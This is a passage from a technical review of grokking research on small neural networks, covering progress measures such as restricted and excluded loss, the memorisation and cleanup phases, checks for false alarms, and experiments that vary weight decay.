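| 12 | 8 | 0.0000002 | 0.0007 | 0.04 | 4 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.0000002 | 1.1 | 0.00001 | 0.00002 |

The training loss doesn't change, while excluded loss rises and restricted loss falls. In the middle row, the circuit alone would answer every pair correctly, but the network gets every new pair wrong because the memorised part outweighs the circuit.

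Nanda and colleagues also track two quantities that don't depend on the list of key frequencies. The first is the sum of the squared weights. The second is the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is zero when all values are equal and approaches one when a few values make up nearly the whole total. They apply it to the sizes of the waves in the embedding and in the weights between neurons and scores. If five of the 56 frequencies had equal size and the rest had none, the coefficient would be 0.91.

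### Memorisation, circuit formation and cleanup

The measures divide the run into three phases. The first, memorisation, lasts until about epoch 1,400. Training loss and excluded loss fall together, while restricted loss and test loss stay high and the Gini coefficient barely changes. The network is fitting its training pairs without using the key frequencies. Memorisation also ended at around epoch 1,400 in the four runs from other starting points.

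During circuit formation, from epoch 1,400 to 9,400, excluded loss rises while training loss stays flat. The network still gets the same training pairs right, but it relies more and more on the key frequencies to do so. Restricted loss and the sum of squared weights both begin to fall.

Training keeps changing the network even after it answers every training pair correctly. The loss is never exactly zero, and weight decay keeps shrinking the weights that hold the memorised answers, so training has to keep restoring them. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the circuit forms because it achieves the same loss with smaller weights. Memorising takes more total weight as the number of training pairs grows, while the circuit needs the same amount however many pairs there are. In line with this, excluded loss did not rise in a run without weight decay.

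They also speculate that the circuit's growth speeds up because its parts reinforce one another, as Barak and colleagues proved for the weights in their network of blocks.

In the cleanup phase, from epoch 9,400 to 14,000, test loss drops suddenly. Excluded loss levels off, restricted loss continues to fall, the sum of squared weights drops sharply, and the Gini coefficient climbs steeply as the other frequencies disappear from the weights.

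Test loss does not fall until cleanup because the weights that hold the memorised answers also produce scores for new pairs, and these scores favour wrong answers. Nanda and colleagues confirmed this by measuring the accuracy of the checkpoints when they kept only the key frequencies. This accuracy rose before the real test accuracy did, so the circuit could already answer new pairs while the rest of the network was still interfering with its output.

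The memorised part probably disappears quickly because, once the circuit can fit the training pairs by itself, the memorised weights hardly lower the training loss, so weight decay removes them easily.

### How separate the phases are

Nanda and colleagues write that the circuit forms well before grokking occurs, but other measurements suggest that the two overlap more. Fuentes and colleagues found that test accuracy was already 51% at epoch 9,400, when the cleanup phase is supposed to begin, which puts the start of cleanup in the middle of the jump in test accuracy.

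Test loss also began to fall earlier than the description of the phases implies. Fuentes and colleagues found that it peaked at epoch 1,420 and had completed 5% of its fall by epoch 2,390 and 95% by epoch 9,830. This is less of a contradiction than it seems, because they measured the fall on a linear scale. A plot that shows losses down to 10⁻⁷ needs a logarithmic axis, on which a fall from 20 to 2 is a small step near the top.

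Fuentes and colleagues also tracked the share of the variation in the scores that the five key frequencies account for. It was 2.8% at epoch 2,400, rose from 10% to 90% between epochs 5,400 and 11,400, and was 97% at epoch 40,000. The share can rise because the circuit grows or because the memorised part shrinks, so it can't separate circuit formation from cleanup or show whether the circuit was still growing when the network generalised.

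An independent rerun suggests that the circuit forms in pieces. 575-lab's *Grokking on modular addition*, a public release of training runs, includes 400 checkpoints of a transformer trained with nearly the same settings. Training accuracy passed 99% at epoch 136, and test accuracy passed 90% at epoch 10,017. The trained network used four frequencies, and 575-lab measured when the embedding arranged the numbers in a clean circle at each one. Frequency 34 reached that point at epoch 4,100, frequency 21 at 8,400, frequency 44 at 9,600 and frequency 26 at 10,300, just after the jump in test accuracy.

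This run also made hidden progress thousands of epochs before the jump, but only two of the four circles were clean by epoch 9,000. Since a single frequency gives the right answer only a tiny lead, the arrival of the other two may have contributed to the jump as much as the removal of memorised answers did. This is a guess, because 575-lab examined only the embedding, and a circle there doesn't show that the later layers use it.

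The phases can also look different in other networks. He and colleagues trained their network on 75% of the table modulo 23, with a weight decay of 2, and likewise divided the run into three phases. During memorisation, the network learned its training pairs and their mirror images in the test set, such as 5 + 3 when it had seen 3 + 5, but no other test pairs. Each neuron already contained a mixture of frequencies, one of which was growing faster than the rest.

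Test loss then dropped sharply while the total size of the weights was still increasing. According to He and colleagues, this happened because the leading frequency in each neuron kept growing while weight decay removed the others. In the last phase, which began around step 10,000, weight decay dominated and test accuracy rose slowly towards 100%. In the transformer of Nanda and colleagues, by contrast, the sum of squared weights had been falling for about 8,000 epochs before test loss dropped. A larger share of training data and a smaller modulus might account for the difference, but no experiment has separated these factors. Either way, a network can reach a Fourier solution without following the order of events that Nanda and colleagues found.

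### Limits of the method

Restricted and excluded loss both require the list of key frequencies, which comes from the finished network. A researcher watching the run at epoch 3,000 would not yet have that list and could not rely on one from an earlier run. Two of 575-lab's runs had the same settings, data and random seed, but one ended with four key frequencies and the other with five. 575-lab attributes this to tiny rounding differences in the processor's arithmetic that grew over 40,000 steps.

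The starting weights probably have some influence on which frequencies a network uses. All four frequencies of the first run were among the five of the second, an overlap that would almost never happen if each network's frequencies were drawn independently from the 56 possible. The second run's fifth frequency, 6, also grew for a while in the first run before dying out.

This fits a mechanism that He and colleagues call a lottery ticket. Each neuron starts with a random mixture of all frequencies, and training amplifies all of them. The frequency that comes to dominate tends to start large, with its waves in the input and output weights already lined up. He and colleagues prove this for networks with small starting weights and neurons that square their input, trained on the whole table. In the transformer, the starting weights may similarly favour a handful of frequencies without determining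 which of them survive.

Nanda and colleagues offer a partial workaround, which is to compute excluded loss separately for each of the 56 frequencies and take the highest value. This gave broadly similar curves and doesn't require knowing which frequencies the network will end up using. But a researcher still has to know that the network computes with waves, which Nanda and colleagues learned only by reverse-engineering the trained network.

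Nanda and colleagues did this largely by hand, for a small network that solves one task with one circuit. Larger models have many circuits for much harder tasks, and a measure based on the waves used for addition modulo 113 has no obvious meaning for them. The researchers therefore think larger models will need automated analysis or progress measures that do not depend on the task.

Neither the measures nor the end of memorisation predicts when the jump will happen. The five runs by Nanda and colleagues all finished memorising at about the same epoch but then generalised at different times.

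## Measures for other tasks and for unknown algorithms

Restricted and excluded loss, in their original form, work only for modular addition. Some researchers have since reverse-engineered networks trained on other tasks, or searched networks for the steps of a textbook algorithm. Others have looked for measures they can compute without knowing how a network solves its task.

### Combining permutations

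Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, applied the method of Nanda and colleagues to permutations, which are ways of reordering objects. The 120 permutations of five objects form the group S5. The network has to learn which single permutation has the same effect as one permutation followed by another. Chughtai and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer of 128 neurons on 40% of the 14,400 possible pairs, and it grokked.

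The network represents each permutation by a matrix, a square table of numbers. Multiplying the matrices of a and b gives the matrix of the combined permutation. For each candidate answer c, the network in effect multiplies this product by the matrix that undoes c. If c is right, the two cancel and leave the identity matrix, which changes nothing. The network scores c by the trace of the result, which is the sum of the numbers on its diagonal and is largest for the identity matrix.

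For the simplest matrices of this kind, the trace is the number of objects that end up where they started. The right answer leaves all five in place, while a wrong one leaves at most three because moving one object always displaces another. The network uses smaller, four-by-four matrices, called the standard representation, whose traces are lower by one, so the right answer scores 4 and the others at most 2. It also uses the sign representation, a single number that is +1 for permutations made of an even number of swaps and −1 for the rest. The sign alone can't identify the answer because 59 wrong candidates share it.

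Adding by rotation is a special case of this algorithm. The two-by-two matrix for a rotation by an angle θ has trace 2cos θ, the same cosine score that the addition network computes.

The standard and sign representations account for about 85% of the variation in the permutation network's scores. When Chughtai and colleagues kept only this part, test loss fell by 70%. When they removed it, the loss rose from about 0.000002 to 7.6, which is worse than the 4.8 that a uniform guess would give.

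They then computed both progress measures throughout training. The hidden layer's activity has 128 dimensions, and 17 of them carry the combined permutation's matrices. Restricted loss is calculated with only these 17 dimensions, and excluded loss is calculated with them removed. Memorisation lasted until about epoch 2,000, circuit formation until 87,000 and cleanup until 120,000.

Chughtai and colleagues describe these phases as partially overlapping. During cleanup, excluded loss was still rising and restricted loss was still falling, so the network was still growing more reliant on the circuit. Part of the circuit also formed much earlier than the phases suggest. The network learned the sign representation around epoch 250, in the middle of memorisation, but the standard representation only around epoch 50,000.

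Learning the early part of the circuit is a poor sign that a network will generalise. When Chughtai and colleagues varied the size of the hidden layer, their networks consistently learned the sign representation early, even those that never generalised.

In another run, with a different random seed, test loss fell sharply twice. It first fell after the standard circuit was in place, as the memorised answers were disappearing. It then levelled off while the network learned a further circuit, which uses five-by-five matrices, around epoch 100,000, and fell again afterwards. A researcher who tracked only the standard representation could not have explained the second fall. Over 50 runs, the networks differed in both the number and the choice of representations they learned, so each network needs its own list of representations to track.

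The measures also fit some networks better than others. Chughtai and colleagues studied seven groups, with four runs for each group and architecture. For the transformers that added modulo 118, restricted loss averaged 0.26 at the end of training, while the full networks' test loss averaged 0.0000002. At least one of these networks must have relied on something that restricted loss leaves out.

### Equal accuracy with different circuits

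Two networks can solve the same task equally well and still need different measures. Zhong and colleagues describe two solutions for modular addition in *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023). The Clock is the rotation method, which multiplies the waves of a and b to reach the angle of their sum. The Pizza averages the two points. In the earlier example modulo 7, the number 3 is at 154.3° and 5 is at 257.1°, so their average is at 205.7°. Doubling this angle gives 411.4°, or 51.4° after subtracting a full turn, which is the position of the correct answer, 1.

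The further apart a and b are on the circle, the closer their average is to the centre. Its distance from the centre is |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, which is 0.62 in this example and almost zero when the two points are nearly opposite. The Pizza's score for a candidate c is therefore roughly |cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos(w(a + b − c)), while the Clock's is cos(w(a + b − c)). Each frequency contributes very little to a Pizza network's score for some pairs, so the network has to rely on its other frequencies for those pairs.

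Restricted loss would misdescribe such a network because it keeps only the waves in a + b, which amounts to replacing the first factor with its average of about 0.64. The restricted scores would be equally strong for every pair, unlike the network's real scores. Restricted loss could therefore be low before the network could handle its most difficult pairs. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues dispute that the Clock and the Pizza are different algorithms, but a measure still has to match the scores a network produces.

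### Probing for the steps of a textbook algorithm

Reverse-engineering every network would be slow. In *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*, Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2026) started from the textbook algorithm for each task and probed the networks for its intermediate results. Across 18,544 runs, they trained transformers on ten tasks, including binary addition, multiplication, graph search, and finding the stretch of a list with the largest sum.

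In binary addition, the model reads two numbers and writes their sum one bit at a time, starting with the lowest. Each later bit is the parity of three bits, one from each number and the carry, so it is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. Without the bit from either number, the model can predict the answer no better than chance, and without the carry it does little better, except at the lowest positions, where carries are less common. A model can therefore learn much of what it needs while its loss barely improves.

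For six of the ten tasks, as Naidu and colleagues increased the computing power, the best loss they could reach stayed flat or fell slowly over a wide range, then dropped steeply. They saw similar drops within single training runs.

Naidu and colleagues trained a separate probe for every layer and text position, using 10,000 examples for each, and compared the results with those from probes of networks with random weights. Before the loss dropped, the probes could already recover the carries in addition problems. In breadth-first search, which explores a graph outwards from a starting point, they could recover the queue of points still to explore. Naidu and colleagues call intermediate results that appear before the drop "quiet features" and those that appear during or after it "loud features".

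No model saw any example more than once, so this is not grokking in the strict sense. The plateau is the same kind as the one in sparse parity.

To find out whether the models used the quiet features, Naidu and colleagues removed from the activations the direction along which a probe reads the feature. The probe could then do no better than assign equal probability to both values. They compared the damage with the effect of removing a random direction:

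| Feature removed | Task | Extra accuracy lost (percentage points), by input size |
|---|---|---|
| Carry | Addition | 41.2 at size 16, 50.4 at size 32, 75.1 at size 64 |
| Next bit of first number | Addition | 0.0 at size 16, 92.7 at size 32, 6.4 at size 64 |
| Carry | Multiplication | 20.3 at size 16 |
| Next bit of first number | Multiplication | 0.05 at size 16 |
| Queue | Breadth-first search | 43.6 at size 11 |
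| Whether the previous number is negative | Largest-sum stretch | 4.1 at size 64 |

Single features were therefore often, but not always, necessary. Removing the next bit of the first number made no real difference at size 16, perhaps because the model had another copy that the probe did not detect.

A random direction is also easy to beat as a comparison, since most directions in a large network probably carry little information about the task. The models in this test must already have learned their tasks, because a model at chance has no accuracy to lose. The test therefore does not show whether the early appearance of the features causes the drop in loss.

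After the drop, many of the features also once again became harder for the probes to read. The 2025 version of *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* describes them as disappearing. The later version adds that the probes still did better than on random networks. Both versions suggest that models trained with the most computing power may represent the information differently. A progress measure built from these probes would seem to go backwards just after the model succeeded.

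### A Fourier measure with windows fixed in advance

The Fourier fraction of Kumar and Sankaranarayanan uses the fact that the right answer in modular addition depends only on a + b, but it doesn't require a list of frequencies. To compute it, one averages each neuron's output over all pairs with the same sum. The Fourier fraction is then

A = (variation of these averages) / (total variation of the outputs),

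where variation means squared deviation from the neuron's overall mean, added up over all pairs and all neurons. It is one if every neuron's output depends only on the sum, and zero if the averages are all equal.

Even an ideal network can score well below one. Suppose a neuron squares the sum of a wave in a and a wave in b:

(cos wa + cos wb)² = 1 + ½ cos 2wa + ½ cos 2wb + cos w(a + b) + cos w(a − b)

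Each wave's share of the variation is proportional to the square of its size, so the useful wave, the one in a + b, contributes 1/(¼ + ¼ + 1 + 1), or 40%. A table of random numbers would score about 0.03 for addition modulo 31.

Kumar and Sankaranarayanan also fixed the window for measuring a plateau in advance, from update 4,500 to update 12,000, because someone who has already seen the curves can pick out the flattest stretch. They then trained 20 networks with one hidden layer to add modulo 31, each with new starting weights and a new training set. They measured flatness as the highest training loss in the window divided by the lowest, minus one, using every update without smoothing.

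By this measure the loss varied by 6.3 to 7.8%, and every network answered all the training pairs correctly throughout the window. Test accuracy rose from zero to above 90% in every run, and the Fourier fraction rose from about 0.02 to 0.12. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan also fitted a new output layer to the hidden activations, using only the training pairs. Its accuracy on the test pairs passed 90% more than 3,000 updates before that of the network's own output layer.

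The results were less consistent in deeper networks. With three to five hidden layers and a modulus of 31, nearly every run met a joint criterion that Kumar and Sankaranarayanan had set beforehand. With moduli of 47 and 61, networks with three and four hidden layers rarely met it. Nearly all of these runs met another preset criterion, but the researchers chose its windows after seeing the runs, so meeting it is weaker evidence of a plateau. In one-block transformers, the training loss rose instead of staying flat while test accuracy approached 100%.

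### Separating the representation from the readout

Clauw, Stramaglia and Marinazzo made an early attempt at an information-theoretic measure for any task in *Information-Theoretic Progress Measures reveal Grokking is an Emergent Phase Transition* (2024). Gu and colleagues list it as a separate line of research on progress measures. More recent general measures use the geometry of a network's activations.

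*Two Speeds of Learning* splits a network into two parts, f(x) = Wφ(x). The representation φ(x) is the list of activations just before the last layer, and the readout W contains the weights that turn those activations into scores. Every network with a linear last layer can be split this way, whatever its task.

Their main measure of the representation is the critical dimension. Suppose the representation consists of N numbers, and one projects it at random onto a space with n dimensions. Let p(n) be the probability that a flat boundary can still separate two classes of examples after the projection. The critical dimension is

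N_crit = (1 − p(1)) + (1 − p(2)) + … + (1 − p(N)).

If the classes were always separable in ten or more dimensions and never in fewer, this sum would be 9. A lower sum means the classes are easier to separate.

The researchers also fit a new readout to the representation and compare its accuracy with the network's own. If the new readout does much better, the network isn't making full use of its representation. A third measure, alignment, is how closely the similarities between representations match the labels. If alignment is higher on training examples than on test examples, further changes to the readout will favour the training examples.

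They applied these measures to modular addition, permutations and sparse parity, with three seeds for each combination of task and architecture. The critical dimension fell gradually. On training examples, 20 to 80% of its total fall came before test accuracy began to rise, and on test examples, 5 to 50% did. These shares include the fall before the network had fitted its training data, so the share during the plateau itself is smaller.

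Alignment was higher on training examples than on test examples during the plateau, and the difference faded as the network generalised. The difference was much smaller in comparison runs that did not grok. The researchers present all of these measures as diagnostics rather than as warnings of a coming jump. Their main results include no threshold for predicting a jump, and therefore no lead time in steps or false-alarm rate.

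### An example of grokking on images

The same measures led the researchers to reject a known example of grokking outside arithmetic. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark had reported late generalisation in a network trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digit images. Barez and colleagues cite work by Liu and colleagues as evidence that grokking occurs beyond algorithmic tasks. But Liu, Michaud and Tegmark used an unusual setup for MNIST, multiplying the starting weights by more than four and training on only 1,000 of the 60,000 training images.

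*Two Speeds of Learning* examined this example and found that the representation got worse before the jump. The critical dimension rose, and a new readout fitted to the representation became less accurate. The gap between training and test accuracy was much larger for the network's own readout than for the new one. With ordinary starting weights and the full training set, the delay and these warning signs disappeared. The paper concludes that the recipe had damaged the representation and left the readout poorly adjusted to it, and that the late rise in accuracy did not come from a gradually improving representation.

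The MNIST run counts as grokking if the term means only that accuracy rises long after the network has fitted its training data. The unusual training setup doesn't disqualify it by itself, because small training sets also help to produce grokking in arithmetic. A better argument against counting it is that the representation deteriorated during the MNIST plateau, whereas it improved in the arithmetic tasks. The comparison removed both unusual features of the setup at once, so it can't show which of them caused the delay.

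The researchers add that the network reached only about 80% test accuracy, while a support vector machine, an older type of classifier, can reach nearly 98%. The support vector machine's figure presumably comes from training on many more than 1,000 images, in which case it is a poor benchmark for this network.

### The distance between classes

Golwala (2026), in *ILDR*, proposes a simpler geometric measure, the inter/intra-class distance ratio. It also uses the activations just before the last layer. For each class, one finds the centre of its test examples. The measure is then

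ILDR = Inter / (Intra + ε),

where Inter is the average squared distance between the centres of two classes, Intra is the average squared distance between an example and the centre of its own class, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If the centres were 4 units apart and every example were 2 units from its centre, the ratio would be 16/4 = 4.

Golwala raises an alarm when the ratio exceeds 2.5 times its value at step 3,000, and dates the jump to the first check at which test accuracy exceeds 95%. In eight runs on multiplication modulo 97, the alarm came 500 to 1,300 steps before the jump, with an average of 950. In single runs on other tasks, the lead was 400 steps for addition, 2,900 for division and 14,800 for permutations of five objects. A simple alarm based on the total size of the weights also came 12,600 steps early in the permutation run, but it was late in all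 eight multiplication runs.

The alarm gave no advance warning when the network trained on 40% or 50% of the multiplication table. Golwala argues that with so much data, the representation improves and the network generalises at nearly the same time. But the network trained on 40% had already passed 95% accuracy by step 3,000, the step used as the baseline, so the alarm could not have come before the jump.

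The alarm also gives much less warning of the start of the jump than of 95% accuracy. In a separate experiment, Golwala recorded test accuracy 200 steps after the alarm in five runs and found 7%, 32%, 35%, 37% and 99%. Chance is about 1%, so accuracy had begun to climb in every run by then. Computing the ratio requires labelled test examples, so a researcher could have measured accuracy on them instead, and an alarm set at 5% accuracy might have gone off about as early.

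The ratio is also costly to compute. Checking it every 100 steps on 1,000 examples added 41% to the training time.

Golwala's experiments can't give a false-alarm rate, because every run that Golwala left undisturbed went on to generalise.

### Testing for false alarms

*Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* (2026) includes runs that could not generalise because their training labels were random. It compares alarms that need no test labels. Each one goes off when some quantity rises more than three standard deviations above its average over an opening stretch of training, the baseline window. One such quantity is Fourier concentration, which is high when a few waves dominate the first layer's weights. Another is the size of the gradient. These are the results for 15 networks that grokked and five trained on random labels:

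| Quantity | Baseline window (steps) | Early alarms | False alarms | Median lead (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier concentration | 2,500 | 15 of 15 | 5 of 5 | 10,000 |
| Fourier concentration | 5,000 | 15 of 15 | 5 of 5 | 7,500 |
| Fourier concentration | 10,000 | 15 of 15 | 5 of 5 | 2,500 |
| Gradient size | 2,500 | 15 of 15 | 5 of 5 | 9,000 |
| Gradient size | 5,000 | 15 of 15 | 0 of 5 | 2,500 |

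The Fourier concentration alarm nearly always went off as soon as the baseline window ended, so its lead depended on the choice of window. In each of the measure's three rows, the window and the lead add up to 12,500 steps. Without the random-label runs, Fourier concentration would look like an excellent predictor.

The gradient alarm with a 5,000-step window was the only one of 63 combinations of quantity, window and threshold that was early in every run and had no false alarms. *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* therefore treats the result as exploratory. Five runs are also too few to rule out a high false-alarm rate. If the true rate were 45%, five runs would have a 5% chance of producing no false alarms (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05).

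Lead times and false alarms also trade off against each other. *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* (2026) reports that, across five runs that grokked and 12 that did not, lower thresholds gave earlier alarms but more false ones. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) addresses one source of false alarms by requiring its measure both to reach ten times its starting level and to pass a fixed minimum. Without the minimum, random noise could set off the alarm whenever the starting level was close to zero.

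*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) criticises earlier work on the spectra of networks for reporting neither lead times nor false-alarm rates. Its own spectral indicator, which needed no labels, looked promising at first but failed a confirmation test.

### Generality and meaning

General measures are easier to apply to a new task, but their values are harder to interpret. A restricted loss of 0.1 means that the circuit alone would typically give the right answer a probability of about 90%. An ILDR of 2.5 times its baseline cannot be converted into a probability in this way, and test accuracy shortly after the ILDR reached that level ranged from 7% to 99%. The Fourier fraction is harder to interpret than restricted loss but easier than the ILDR, because a value such as 0.12 can be compared with the score of an ideal network, which may be only 0.4.

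Knowing the algorithm doesn't guarantee a meaningful measure either. In *Seeking an “Effective Loss” for Grokking in Modular Addition*, Chryseis Liu (2026) used He and colleagues' account of their network to build a score for how well the waves in each neuron's input and output weights line up. In one run, the score had a correlation of 0.85 with test accuracy, but the total size of the weights had a correlation of 0.94. After controlling for the size of the weights and similar quantities, Liu found no evidence that better alignment went with higher accuracy.

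The score also depended on the coordinate system used for the weights. The software stored them in one system, while the theory used another. Scores computed in the two systems had a correlation of −0.99, so one rose almost exactly when the other fell. Someone who knew the algorithm but used the wrong coordinates would have seen the trend in reverse.

A specific measure can miss any part of the computation that the researcher didn't know to look for, such as the second circuit in the permutation run. When nobody knows a task's algorithm, researchers can only use general measures, which can respond to changes unrelated to generalisation, as Fourier concentration did on random labels. The best protection against this is to compute the measure on many networks that never generalise.

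## Experiments that change the course of training

Researchers test whether a progress measure tracks the cause of the jump by changing one thing about training and checking whether the measure and the jump respond together. Most of these experiments vary weight decay, because Nanda and colleagues think it favours the circuit and removes the memorised answers.

### Removing weight decay

When Nanda and colleagues switched weight decay off, the network never generalised and excluded loss never rose, so the measure and the jump disappeared together. The strength of weight decay also affected the delay. Networks took about 20,000 epochs to generalise at a strength of 0.3, 5,000 to 10,000 at the usual strength of 1, and 3,000 at a strength of 3. (The paper's text apparently swaps the figures for 0.3 and 3, since it also states that weaker weight decay makes grokking slower.)

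The Gini coefficient tracked generalisation less well in these experiments. Nanda and colleagues replaced weight decay with dropout, which switches off randomly chosen neurons at each update, and the networks still grokked at dropout rates of 20% and 50%. With 50% dropout, two of the three networks ended with a test loss below 10⁻⁸, yet the Gini coefficient of their embeddings was only about 0.25, compared with 0.62 to 0.80 in similar networks trained with weight decay. A network can therefore generalise without concentrating its embedding on a few frequencies.

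Weight decay isn't always necessary either. *Grokking* had already reported a run without it, and *When Data Falls Short* (2025) describes networks that generalised late on modular addition and subtraction without weight decay, while the total size of their weights grew throughout. The paper takes this as evidence that the jump doesn't come from weight decay removing memorised answers. The results do show that grokking can happen without this removal, but growing weights don't rule out a switch to a circuit that needs less weight. Without weight decay, a network can keep lowering its training loss by making all its scores larger, so its weights may grow even as it changes circuits.

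### Starting with larger weights

In *Omnigrok* (2022), Liu, Michaud and Tegmark changed the size of the starting weights instead. They first measured how loss depends on the total size of the weights by rescaling them to a fixed size after every update. Training loss was high below a certain size and low above it, while test loss was low only in a middle range.

This suggests a simple explanation for the delay. A network that starts with large weights quickly reaches a nearby solution that fits the training data but does not generalise. Weight decay then shrinks the weights until they reach the middle range. The delay depends on the starting size and the strength of weight decay, much as in the timescale (log α)/λ that Lyu and colleagues found. Consistent with this, larger starting weights produced grokking in tasks that do not normally show it, including the MNIST example.

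*The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) summarises the evidence against treating the weight norm, the total size of a network's weights, as the cause of grokking. Golechha found grokking on images and film reviews outside the expected range of norms, even when there was no weight decay and the weights were growing. Another team extracted a sparse part of a network that generalised faster than a full network with the same weight norm. The norm therefore leaves out something important about how the network uses its weights.

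### Circuit efficiency

In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) argue that training favours efficient circuits, which produce large scores with small weights. Even when every training answer is right, the network can lower its training loss by raising the right answers' scores. This usually requires larger weights, which weight decay penalises. An efficient circuit lowers the loss more for the same penalty, so training gradually strengthens it at the expense of a less efficient one.

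On this account, grokking occurs when a generalising circuit is more efficient than a memorising one but slower to learn. Varma and colleagues illustrate this with two fixed lookup tables, one that is right on all examples and one that is right on training examples but confidently wrong on test examples. Training adjusts only how strongly each table contributes to the output. Each strength is the product of two numbers, and each number grows at a rate proportional to the other, so a table whose numbers start small gains strength slowly.

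Test loss fell late when the generalising table was both more efficient and slower to learn. Test loss never fell when that table was less efficient, and it fell together with training loss when the two tables learned at the same speed. These results show that these conditions are enough to produce grokking, but not that real networks meet them.

Varma and colleagues measured the memorising and generalising circuits separately in transformers trained on addition modulo 113. To isolate memorisation, they trained networks on random labels, which leave nothing to generalise. To isolate generalisation, they trained networks on large parts of the addition table and kept only those whose scores came almost entirely from the waves of the rotation method. As Nanda and colleagues had suggested, memorising more examples required larger weights to produce scores of a given size, while the generalising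 circuit needed weights of the same size regardless of the number of examples.

There should therefore be a critical dataset size at which the two circuits are equally efficient. Suppose that memorising requires 0.5 units of squared weight per example and the generalising circuit requires 750 units in total. Memorising would then require less squared weight below 1,500 examples and more above. Doubling weight decay would double the penalty on both circuits and leave the critical size unchanged. Weight decay should thus affect how long the network takes to switch circuits, but not which circuit it eventually uses.

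An experiment by Nanda and colleagues seems to conflict with this. Networks trained on 30% of the table modulo 53, about 840 pairs, generalised with a weight decay of 5 but not with a weight decay of 1. The experiment can't rule out that the networks with weaker weight decay would have generalised after more training, in which case there would be no conflict.

### Ungrokking and semi-grokking

The critical size implies that a network that has already generalised should lose this ability if it continues training on too few examples, because memorising becomes more efficient. Varma and colleagues call this ungrokking and were the first to test it. They trained networks on the whole addition table and then continued on only a small part of it. Test accuracy fell almost to zero when that part was below a certain size, and stayed high when it was above.

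As predicted, the final accuracy also did not depend on the strength of weight decay, and the curves for different strengths almost coincided. Ordinary forgetting usually involves learning new material that displaces the old, so it would not obviously produce either result. The researchers found similar behaviour on several other tasks.

Near the critical dataset size, a network might end up with a mixture of both circuits and generalise only partly, which Varma and colleagues call semi-grokking. Their theory makes this possible but not certain, because training could also settle on one circuit alone. Semi-grokking is hard to produce because generalisation takes extremely long with so little data, and the critical size differs between random starts. The researchers trained 200 networks on 1,500 to 2,050 pairs, and at least six ended with partial generalisation. In one, test accuracy rose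 late to 83%. Many others stayed at middling accuracy for millions of epochs before generalising fully, so some of the six might have done so too with more training.

Ungrokking is stronger evidence than semi-grokking. Changing only the training data reverses the jump, and this happens at a point that the theory predicts should exist. Semi-grokking occurred in six of 200 runs, which shows at most that it can happen.

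Varma and colleagues consider the dependence on weight decay the biggest limitation of their theory. They suspect, but have not tested, that gradient descent itself also favours efficient circuits, though more weakly than weight decay does. This would explain why networks without weight decay can still grok, only more slowly.

### Short pulses of weight decay

Lin and Wang tested when weight decay matters by changing it for only 500 epochs at a time, then restoring it and recording when the network generalised. Changing it for an entire run can't show this timing. Each test started from a complete saved copy of a run, including the optimiser's internal state, so the temporary change in weight decay was the only difference from the undisturbed run's training.

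Lin and Wang started pulses every 25 epochs, from the moment the network fitted its training data until 1,000 epochs before it reached 95% test accuracy. At each starting point they tried ten pulses, which raised or lowered weight decay by 0.05 to 0.25. The three tasks were to tell whether two numbers from 0 to 47 have the same parity, to compute the parity of three hidden bits out of 50, and to add modulo 67. In total, they studied 70 undisturbed runs and 239,260 branches.

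In one parity-matching run, the network fitted its training data at epoch 375 and reached 95% test accuracy around epoch 9,600. Brief changes to weight decay, or pulses, had inconsistent effects on the time of generalisation when applied before about epoch 5,000. A stronger pulse could have a smaller effect than a weaker one, or the opposite effect. From about epoch 5,000 to 5,500 onwards, larger increases in weight decay consistently made the network generalise earlier, and larger decreases made it generalise later. Test accuracy was still at chance when this pattern began and did not reach 90% for roughly another 4,000 epochs.

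Lin and Wang also measured how closely the shifts in time followed a straight line as the dose increased. Five random values produce an average R² of 0.25, so the researchers rescaled R² to make random values average zero and a perfect line score one. Averaged over the 30 parity-matching runs, the score rose during the plateau and came close to one near its end. The other two tasks showed the same change from disorder to order, on different timescales.

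The pulses also affected which solution the network reached. For each branch, Lin and Wang took its weights and those of the undisturbed run when each reached 95% test accuracy, then measured the test loss at points on a straight line between them. In the parity-matching task, the loss rose between the two sets of weights after early pulses, which suggests that the networks had reached separate solutions. After later pulses, this rise almost disappeared, although the pulses still changed when the network generalised.

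The network's eventual solution thus seems fixed by late in the plateau, and weight decay mainly controls how fast the network reaches it. This fits the theory that weight decay drives a slow drift after fitting. In the addition task, however, the barriers were low well before the effects became ordered, so the two changes needn't happen together.

Lin and Wang repeated the experiment in a network that adds modulo 97, using an ℓ₁ penalty, which penalises the sum of the weights' absolute values. Raising the penalty made generalisation happen earlier, and lowering it made it happen later, but larger changes consistently had larger effects only close to the jump. Nanda and colleagues had never seen grokking with an ℓ₁ penalty. Their weakest penalty coefficient was 1, while Lin and Wang used 0.000005, so the penalty in the earlier networks may have been far too strong.

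The results for the parity-matching and sparse parity tasks come from selected runs. Of 1,000 parity-matching runs, 177 generalised to 95% accuracy and 105 had the required long plateau and sharp jump. Lin and Wang used the first 30 of those 105. In the sparse parity task, 24 of 508 runs qualified. They did not select runs in the addition task, and all 16 showed the pattern, so selection can't be the whole explanation for it.

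### What the existing measures missed

One finding from the parity-matching task complicates the use of progress measures. The total size of the weights was nearly constant, and its small changes (within about 4%) had almost no correlation with changes in how orderly the pulse effects were (median correlation −0.03 over 30 runs).

Weight decay had an effect even when the total stayed constant. At the settings Lin and Wang used, it removed 0.5% of every weight at each update. Alone, it would have shrunk the weights to about 8% of their size in 500 epochs, so updates from the training loss must have been restoring them almost as fast. In the sparse parity and addition tasks, the total fell more clearly late in training.

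Lin and Wang also computed a restricted loss by keeping only the checkerboard pattern in the network's scores, because the correct answers in parity matching form a checkerboard on the table of all pairs. In the four runs they examined, after a plateau of thousands of epochs, the restricted loss started to fall only about 50 epochs before the ordinary test loss. They recorded both losses every 25 epochs at that stage, so the lead was about two readings.

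Other measures did no better. Excluded loss kept falling during the plateau and rose only near the jump. The weights' distance from their starting values, which had revealed progress in sparse parity, levelled off early. The checkerboard pattern was almost absent from the last hidden layer until test loss fell.

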